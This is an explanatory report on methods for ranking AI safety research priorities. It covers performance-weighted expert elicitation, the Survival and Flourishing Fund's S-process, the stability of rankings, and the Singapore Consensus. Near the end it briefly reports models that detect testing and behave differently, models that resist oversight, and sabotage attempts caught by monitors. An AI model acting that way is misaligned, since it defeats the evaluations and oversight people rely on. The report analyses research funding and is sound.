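Experts' information scores vary much less than their statistical accuracy scores, so accuracy mostly determines the weights. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

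### Do the weights work on new questions?

Those 33 studies, conducted between 2006 and 2015, had panels of 4 to 21 experts who each answered 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting, which bases experts' weights on their measured accuracy, gave a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of them. But Colson and Cooke calculated that score on the same questions that set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

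For a fairer test, they set the weights with about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-weighted panel scored higher than the equally weighted panel in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001. On average, the weighted panel's combined score was 3.36 times that of the equally weighted panel on the original questions, but only 1.44 times on the held-out ones.

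The weighted panels scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels but had only about 75% of their statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since accuracy scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands. Still, a funder who mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weights.

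The advantage also varied from study to study. It tended to be larger when the best expert on the panel was more accurate, while the number of experts or test questions made no clear difference. In the study where performance weights did worst, the panel had no good expert to favor. The best expert's statistical accuracy was only 0.03, and the performance-weighted panel scored less than half as well on held-out questions as the equally weighted one.

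Critics have questioned whether performance weights are better than equal weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the method on 14 earlier studies by removing one test question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

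Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, an argument he also makes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the panel's forecast is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives heads a 68% chance and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted panel does badly on every toss.

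The example shows a problem with the critics' test, but the classical model has a related weakness. Colson and Cooke note that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. An expert's weight may depend heavily on whether the organiser included a particular question. Cooke also has an interest in defending his own method. In a separate analysis of 62 earlier studies, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 45, though the team later corrected some minor coding errors.

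The evidence favours performance weights when, as in the studies, experts estimate measurable quantities and the organiser can find enough similar questions with known answers, but ranking research priorities meets neither condition.

### Testing AI safety experts

Because a ranking of research areas has no answer key, a panel that wants performance weights would have to test its experts on related questions, such as:

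- What will the best score on a named benchmark be in six months?
- How many percentage points will a new monitoring method add to the share of sabotage attempts caught in an experiment that ends next month?
- How much did a finished security project cost, and how late was it?

Burgman and colleagues suggest prepublication results and data from earlier case studies as sources of test questions. AI companies and academic groups have plenty of both, if they will share them. About ten questions, each asking for three numbers, would add about 30 answers to the questionnaire.

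The weights would then rest on the assumption that people who predict benchmark scores well also judge well which research would prevent the most harm. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives reason to doubt this, reporting that superior performance in one domain transfers little to others. Forecasting benchmarks and judging safety research are more alike than chess and fraud detection, the paper's example, but it is unknown how much more. Someone might predict test scores well by extending a trend line, without understanding how a dangerous model could get past a safeguard.

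The choice of test questions can also favour particular research areas. If eight out of ten questions are about benchmark results, people who build evaluations will probably do best. They would then get most of the weight, and any bias they have about their own field would have more effect on the final ranking. Burgman and colleagues argue that the people who need the answers have a mandate to run the tests, and that the questions should resemble the ones experts must answer for the decision. A research panel would therefore need test questions from every area on its list, preferably chosen by someone without a favourite area.

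Test scores don't measure the quality of an expert's value judgments either. An expert whose forecasts of benchmark scores are perfectly calibrated has no special authority on whether preventing a million deaths matters more than preventing the collapse of democracy. Importance scores depend partly on such judgments, so weighting experts by performance would give good forecasters more influence over them too.

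A strict cut-off might also remove most of the panel. If fewer than a third of 14 experts were statistically accurate, at most four would keep their votes, and they might all work for AI companies.

An organiser who still wants to use test results can limit the damage by moving the weights part of the way towards equality:

weight = t × performance weight + (1 − t) × equal weight

Here t is the organiser's guess, from 0 to 1, at how well skill on the test transfers to the real task. If t is 0.5, the three experts in the earlier example get weights of 55%, 28% and 17% instead of 77%, 23% and 0%. Nobody has measured t for AI safety, so the organiser should show how the ranking changes for several values of t.

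An organiser could also use performance weights only for questions that resemble the test. For example, the organiser could test the experts who estimate each project's effort by asking them about the cost and duration of finished projects, then give more weight to the effort estimates of those who do well. Judgements of importance would keep equal weights.

### The S-process: weights chosen by the funder

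Private funders can give some advisers more weight than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on grants to charities and companies, many of which work on AI safety. It uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed.

The advisers, called recommenders, each read the applications and draw a curve for each one. The curve shows the marginal value of each additional dollar, which usually falls as the applicant gets more money. The recommenders discuss their curves and revise them. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. A computer then simulates how the money would be spent, and everyone can see what happens if they change a curve. The funder makes the final decision.

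In the simulation, the recommenders more or less take turns giving out money. Each gives the next portion to the applicant for whom it would do the most good, given what that applicant has already received.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 for three applicants, who work on interpretability, monitoring AI agents and data centre security. Two recommenders value each successive $100,000 as follows:

| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
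|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpretability | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Monitoring | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | Security | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Interpretability | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Security | 9 | 8 | 2 |

The recommenders take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. Recommender 1 goes first and chooses interpretability, valuing the funding at 10. Recommender 2 chooses security (9). Recommender 1 values a second $100,000 for interpretability at only 4, so they choose monitoring (8). Recommender 2 chooses security again (8), and recommender 1 chooses monitoring again (7).

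Who gets the last $100,000 depends on which recommender the funder trusts more. Recommender 2 would give it to interpretability (3), leaving each applicant with $200,000. Recommender 1 would give it to monitoring (6), leaving monitoring with $300,000, security with $200,000, and interpretability with $100,000.

### What a ranking loses

If the same two recommenders had only ranked the applicants by the value of their first $100,000, recommender 1 would have put interpretability first, monitoring second and security third. Recommender 2 would have put security first, interpretability second and monitoring third. A Borda count would give interpretability 3 points, security 2 and monitoring 1. Monitoring would come last, although it gets half the money in the simulation if recommender 1 directs the final portion.

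A ranking can't show that the interpretability team needs only a small grant, while the monitoring team could use three times as much almost equally well. Asking which applicant is best overall wouldn't solve this, because the answer depends on the amount. Recommender 1 would put interpretability ahead for the first dollar but monitoring ahead for the full $300,000, which they value at 15 for interpretability and 21 for monitoring.

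The same thing happens with real grants. After its 2025 round, the fund reran the simulation to see where additional money would go (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). With $5 million more, SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, would have received $780,000, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000. With $15 million more, METR would have received $1.21 million and SecureBio $950,000. A donor with $5 million and a donor with $15 million should therefore rank the two organisations differently, even if they share all the recommenders' opinions.

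Marginal-value curves also prevent generous raters from having more influence than strict ones, which can happen when scores are averaged. Each recommender compares only their own numbers, so multiplying all of recommender 2's values by 100 would change nothing in the example.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for its late 2019 round. By 2025 the expected total was $34.92 million. In both *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund lists twelve recommenders in three tracks. The Freedom Track is for uses of AI that prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for uses that empower disadvantaged people.

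In 2025 the fund also used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated adviser whose curves are an average of everyone's, scaled so that each person has equal influence.

| Source of the recommendations in 2025 | Recommenders | Estimate in advance | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
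| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | None | $3.58 million |

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks had the same number of people and the same estimated budget, but the Freedom Track directed nearly eight times as much money. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders probably explain much of this difference, though he could also adjust the final amounts.

Some organisations depended heavily on one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, received a recommendation for $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the synthetic mean. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so conflicts of interest may partly explain the small amount from that track. By contrast, $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, another safety research organisation, came from the synthetic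 mean.

A panel that averages scores tends to favour applicants like FAR AI, which many people rate fairly well. The S-process also funds applicants that a few trusted people rate very highly. This helps unusual ideas, which may look bad to most experts at first, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast direct a lot of money if the funder trusts them.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The main round keeps the same three tracks, with six, three and three recommenders. Climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have separate rounds, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million each. The fund planned to announce the main round's recommendations in September 2026 and the others by the end of November. It changes the recommenders from round to round, so an applicant who fails one year may do better the next.

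### Several funders, and research areas instead of applicants

A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the S-process to coordinate several funders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects its first round to distribute about $20 million and make recommendations by about 23 October. Funders can follow any evaluators, bring their own or choose grants directly. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them, which rewards them for winning funders' trust, whether by judging well or by telling funders what they want to hear.

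Taking turns lets recommenders game the process. If a recommender expects someone else to fund an organisation they both like, they can understate its value and save their own money for something only they support. If both do this, the organisation may get too little. Mowshowitz acknowledges that some gaming is possible, but thinks it would be obvious and that playing honestly works well enough. He has taken part in the fund's process four times and will be an evaluator on the new platform, so he knows it well but isn't neutral.

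Giving money in small portions works badly for projects that need a minimum amount. Suppose the first and second $100,000 for a secure data centre are worth 1 each, and the third, which completes it, is worth 30. In the simple turn-taking procedure, other applicants would keep winning the early turns, and the data centre might never get started. The full $300,000 is worth an average of 10.7 per $100,000, so the data centre deserves funding if the alternatives are worth less. The organiser can fix this by offering the first $300,000 as a single portion.

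A panel that ranks research areas could use the curves without the rest of the process. Asking for curves on all 105 areas in the IAPS survey would be too much work, but a panel could first shortlist ten. Each expert would then estimate the value of the first $1 million, the next $9 million and the next $40 million for each area, 30 numbers in all. This would show whether an area like access control ranks low because extra money would achieve little at any scale, or only because $10 million is too small a budget.

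## Testing a ranking and reporting disagreement

A finished ranking gives each research area one place, such as fourth, but doesn't show whether another panel would have put that area second or twentieth. Organisers can find out with a few tests, listed here from the least work to the most.

| Test | What the organiser does | What it means if the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the experts | Draws new panels at random from the people who took part | The panel is too small to support the order |
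| Leaving out one sector | Recalculates without company staff, then without academics, and so on | The order depends on the mix of people |
| Changing the aggregation rule | Compares the mean with the median or the share of high scores | The order depends on an assumption in the rule |
| Running parallel panels | Recruits several panels in the same way and gives them the same list | The order depends on who happened to come, or how their discussion went |
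| Asking again later | Repeats some questions after a few weeks or a year | Experts' answers vary from day to day, or the field has changed |

Everything above the parallel panels takes an afternoon at a computer, because the organiser already has the scores.

### Ranges of ranks

To resample a panel of nine, a computer draws one expert at random, puts that expert back, and draws again until it has nine. Some experts appear more than once and others not at all. The computer recalculates the ranking from their scores and repeats this 1,000 times. If an area finishes between second and sixth in 90% of the runs, the organiser can report "2–6" instead of a single place. The computer has to draw whole experts, not single ratings, because one person's ratings all reflect how generously that person scores and what they assume.

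Suppose three company researchers, three academics and three officials score five areas from 1 to 5.

| Research area | Company mean | Academic mean | Official mean | Overall mean | Place | Places with one sector left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Data centre security | 4.67 | 3.00 | 4.67 | 4.11 | 3 | 1–4 |
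| Interpretability | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 1–4 |
| Debate | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 5 | 5 |

Evaluations lead monitoring by 0.11 points. Suppose four experts rate evaluations one point above monitoring, three rate them one point below, and two rate both the same. Evaluations would finish ahead of monitoring in about 58% of resampled panels, level in 14% and behind in 28%, so their lead is weak.

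Leaving out a whole sector changes the ranking more. Without the company researchers, the top area is evaluations; without the academics, it is data centre security; and without the officials, it is interpretability. Monitoring is second every time. If the organiser instead ranks areas by the share of experts who score them 4 or 5, and all nine give monitoring at least a 4, monitoring moves up to first. A funder who can pay for only one area might sensibly pick monitoring, even though it ranks second by the published means.

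The organiser should report the range from resampling separately from the range from leaving out sectors. Adding a hundred experts in the same sector proportions would narrow the first range, but it would not remove a real difference of opinion between academics and officials.

Resampling is also unreliable when very few people have rated an area. The top area in the IAPS survey got three importance ratings, all 5s. Every resample of those ratings averages 5.00, which makes the area's average score look completely certain.

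### How many experts a stable ranking needs

Health researchers have tested this on a real ranking. They often use the CHNRI method (named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative), in which experts answer yes-or-no questions about each research idea. According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a typical objection from reviewers was that another group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking.

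Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, examined the objection using an exercise in which 91 experts scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They drew random panels of 15 to 90 people from the 91, 1,000 for each panel size, and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the original top 20. Panels of 15 typically shared 12 of the 20 ideas, panels of 55 shared 15, and panels of 90 shared 16. Two random lists of 20 would share about two. The order of all 205 ideas stabilized at slightly smaller panel sizes, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 at 45 experts.

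Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a reproducible result. Their standard was 15 shared ideas out of 20, which they admit is arbitrary. It still leaves a quarter of the list to chance, which matters a lot for ideas near the bottom, such as the one ranked 18th. They also had only one dataset.

The number refers to people who score the whole list, skipping only questions they feel unable to answer. The IAPS survey had about five ratings per area, far below that number.

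Making a panel larger also doesn't correct for a lopsided mix of experts. When Yoshida and colleagues split their 91 experts by where they worked, the top 20 ideas from high-income countries and from low- or middle-income countries had only 8 in common. Researchers and non-researchers shared 10. Part of this disagreement is chance, because two separate groups will agree less with each other than either does with a panel that includes it. But Yoshida and colleagues think the experts' country made a real difference, and recommend drawing experts from a wide range of backgrounds.

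### What happens when a second panel does the same job

A parallel panel is a harder test of a ranking than resampling, because it brings in new people who hold their own discussion. Resampling can only reuse the opinions of people who took part.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels of nine experts for each of two treatments, hysterectomy and operations to restore blood flow to the heart. They picked the members at random from lists of nominees and kept the mix of specialties the same. Every panel rated the same patient descriptions.

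For the heart operations, any two panels agreed in 94% to 96% of cases on whether treatment was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, they agreed in 70% to 88%.

These percentages overstate how well the panels agreed. If two AI safety panels each picked 10 out of 100 research areas at random, they would still agree on about 82 areas, mainly because both had left them out. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For inappropriate treatment, kappa was only 0.52 for the heart operations and 0.51 for hysterectomy. It was much higher, at 0.83, when the heart panels judged which operations were necessary.

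The remaining disagreement mattered when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's verdicts to real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate could be about twice as high under one panel's verdicts as under another's. The researchers concluded that such criteria may help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves decide anyone's care. A funder could likewise treat a panel's ranking as evidence about broad groups of research areas.

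In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and had 43 reviewers assess applications from the same set of 25. Neither the scores nor the written critiques showed agreement about an application's quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

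Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. Organisers of nominal groups and Delphi surveys often present growing agreement as a sign of quality, but these figures suggest that it is a poor guide to what a second panel would decide.

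Elizabeth Pier, who led the analysis, explained part of the disagreement between reviewers in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

### Agreement is easier at the bottom

The applications in that experiment were all of high quality, so it understates how much reviewers would agree on applications of more varied quality. Ten coaches could agree on who belongs in an Olympic final and still disagree about the order of the eight finalists.

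*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the best ones. A review of earlier studies in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can identify the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones. Scores hardly predicted later success for proposals between the top 2% and the top 20%, the range where funders usually set their cutoff.

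Raters can also agree closely. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, looked at 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme, each scored by three raters. The typical rater's score was about 5 points from the average on a 100-point scale.

The largest recent study falls in between. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications and not from the reviewers or chance. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. The reliability of an average follows from a standard formula:

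reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one review. If r is 0.2, the combined reliability is 0.56 with five reviewers and 0.93 with fifty. The Norwegian funders had three to five reviewers per application, but would have needed roughly 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, which researchers usually call good.

Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed slightly more. So an organiser can't count on a small panel of specialists to produce a stable ranking. This evidence comes from grant applications, and nobody has measured r for research areas. But an organiser who has the individual scores can calculate r and see whether five ratings per area are enough.

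If panels are better at rejecting weak options than at ordering good ones, it makes sense to publish bands, such as a top fifteen in alphabetical order. According to *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her co-authors recommend removing the weaker grant proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery. A funder of AI safety research could instead spread money across the top band.

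### Asking the same people again

An expert may score an area 4 on Monday and 3 on Friday for no particular reason. Hesselberg and colleagues call this occasion noise. To measure it, an organiser can send twenty experts ten of the items again after about three weeks, without showing their old answers. If half the scores change by a point, a gap of 0.1 between two averages deserves little attention.

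Average ratings are steadier than individual ones because many random changes cancel out. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* describes a panel of heart specialists who rated 1,126 reasons for treatment in two rounds. Although individual members were slightly inconsistent, the panel as a whole was very consistent, and most of its ratings stayed the same between rounds.

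### When an average hides two camps

Five scores of 1 and five scores of 5 average 3, and so do ten scores of 3. An organiser can show the difference by printing a small bar chart of the scores next to each average, which takes little space even for 105 areas.

A single measure of agreement can hide large disagreements. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a ranking by 42 experts, reports better statistics than most rankings. It gives a 95% confidence interval for each score and an entropy-based measure of agreement, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and falls as answers spread over more categories. On a five-point scale, an even split between 4 and 5 gets 0.5, and so does an even split between 1 and 5, because the measure ignores how far apart the answers are. The standard deviation distinguishes them, at 0.5 points for the first split and 2 for the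 second.

The organisers of the pandemic ranking also looked for clusters of like-minded experts and found no clear ones. To check for clusters, an organiser first subtracts each expert's average from that expert's scores, so that generous raters aren't grouped together just for being generous. A clustering program then groups experts who favour the same areas. Because these programs find groups even in random data, the organiser should also run the program on shuffled scores, and report groups only if they are clearly tighter in the real scores than in the shuffled ones.

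If the panel splits into camps by sector, a table of results by sector is enough. If the camps don't match sectors, for example because academics are on both sides, the organiser should publish the average for each camp and describe what its members have in common, such as expecting dangerous models within three years.

Outvoted experts should also be able to explain their scores. When at least a fifth of the raters score an item two or more points from the median, the organiser could invite them to write a **minority statement**, a paragraph printed under the item. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues, 2011) proposes a statistical method for identifying proposals whose reviewers disagree unusually strongly, and organisers with a long list could use something similar to decide which items need a statement.

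### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

In a policy Delphi, these disagreements are the main result. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this method in 2024 to ask how Europe should govern AI. Of the 203 experts they invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in total.

In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future for both probability and desirability, and could explain each answer. This separates forecasts from values. For example, 86% thought strong global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely.

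The second round moved on to policy options. Ojanen and colleagues shared only general findings, rather than returning the first scores for revision as in a classic Delphi, and let new people join, because they wanted a wide range of views. They also dropped the ranking questions after respondents complained that many options deserved the same rank. Citizen participation had come last in one of those rankings, although the same experts called it desirable and several stressed its importance in their comments. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the experts may have doubted it would work.

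The experts gave similar scores for how risky AI was, but their comments revealed a difference that readers could not have seen from the scores alone. Some were worried about harm to society in the next few years, and others about threats to human survival.

Ojanen and colleagues also labelled agreement as low, medium or high if 60%, 70% or 80% of the answers fell into two neighbouring categories. These thresholds are generous, since answers spread evenly over five categories would already put 40% in any such pair. By this rule the panel had a "high" consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger models, although 41% called it unlikely and 41% were neutral. The panel also had a high consensus that the EU should not keep relying on industry to regulate itself. Only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry, a gap Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge. Their tables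 give the full distributions.

A policy Delphi of this kind would help a funder find out why its advisers keep disagreeing, but it wouldn't determine what to support first.

### Drafting without ranking

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) took the opposite approach and looked for what everyone could accept. A committee of eight wrote a draft, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it in writing and at a conference in April 2025. After several rounds of changes, the text was meant to contain points of "broad consensus among diverse researchers". The description of the process mentions no vote or threshold for agreement.

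The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and government safety institutes.

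If a minister in Beijing or Washington asks whether work on risk thresholds is a foreign agenda, an official can point to the names on the text from both countries. A survey with 53 anonymous respondents can't offer that kind of legitimacy. The text can also cover more topics. It could keep privacy, for example, without needing a minimum number of people to rate it.

When a conference drafts a list of priorities, topics are easier to add than to remove. Participants have little reason to object when someone asks for a paragraph on their own subject, but anyone who tries to delete a paragraph antagonizes whoever wanted it. A funder with $10 million would learn from the resulting list that evaluations, monitoring and safer training methods all matter, but not which to fund first or whether any of them should get $1 million or $8 million. A conference could still draft the list, which needs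 broad acceptance, and a panel could then score the items on it.

### How quickly a ranking ages

The organisers call *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* a living document and updated it after a second conference in May 2026. The biggest change is that societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse, became a fourth main area. In 2025 it was the last of three topics within the control area. The 2026 edition explains the move by citing a growing number of incidents, which show that prevention alone isn't enough.

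The new edition also picks out three priorities in light of the year's events: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. This comes closer to prioritising, though the edition doesn't rank the three or assign them budgets. A separate report covers the management of AI agents.

So in thirteen months the main headings mostly stayed the same, but the emphasis changed a good deal. A ranking orders topics by emphasis, so it probably goes out of date faster than an unranked list. Dangerous-capability evaluations did very well in the IAPS survey, which closed in March 2025. The 2026 edition describes models that detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which has undermined some existing tests. Experts might now score evaluations higher for importance, because the capabilities have grown,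 and lower for tractability, with an unknown net effect on their rank.

Comparing the two editions doesn't show precisely how much the ranking aged, because the participants changed as well as the field. The committee grew from eight members to fourteen, and many of the participants were new. To separate these effects, an organiser would have to ask the same experts about the same items a year later. Even then, some changes in the ranking wouldn't be evidence of ageing. In the newborn health data, a resampled panel of 90 kept only 16 of the original top 20, so a ranking that keeps 16 after a year may not have aged at all.

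Organisers could repeat the full exercise about every two years. Between rounds, they could ask a smaller group to rescore the top twenty priorities after any major event, such as a serious incident or the arrival of a new funder with $100 million.

### What a published ranking should disclose

- The exact questions, the scale, the budget and period that experts had to assume, and the dates on which they answered.
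- Who paid for the exercise, who wrote the list, and what the organisers and the voters stand to gain from the result.
- How many people the organisers invited, how many answered and how many left between rounds, for each sector.
- Which items the organisers merged, split or dropped, with reasons, and whether they did so before seeing the scores.
- The number of ratings for each item, including "don't know" answers.
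- The distribution of scores for each item, for the whole panel and for every group large enough to protect its members' anonymity.
- The aggregation rule, any weights and the consensus criterion, with the date on which the organisers fixed them.
- First-round scores next to the final ones, if experts could revise their answers.
- A range of ranks from resampling, and the places each item takes without each sector and under at least one other rule.
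- Minority statements, and a note on whether each major dispute concerns forecasts, values or the meaning of the question.
- The individual scores without names, so that others can repeat the calculations. If the panel is too small for that, the organisers can let an independent statistician check them.
- A date after which readers should stop relying on the order, and the events that would make it out of date sooner.
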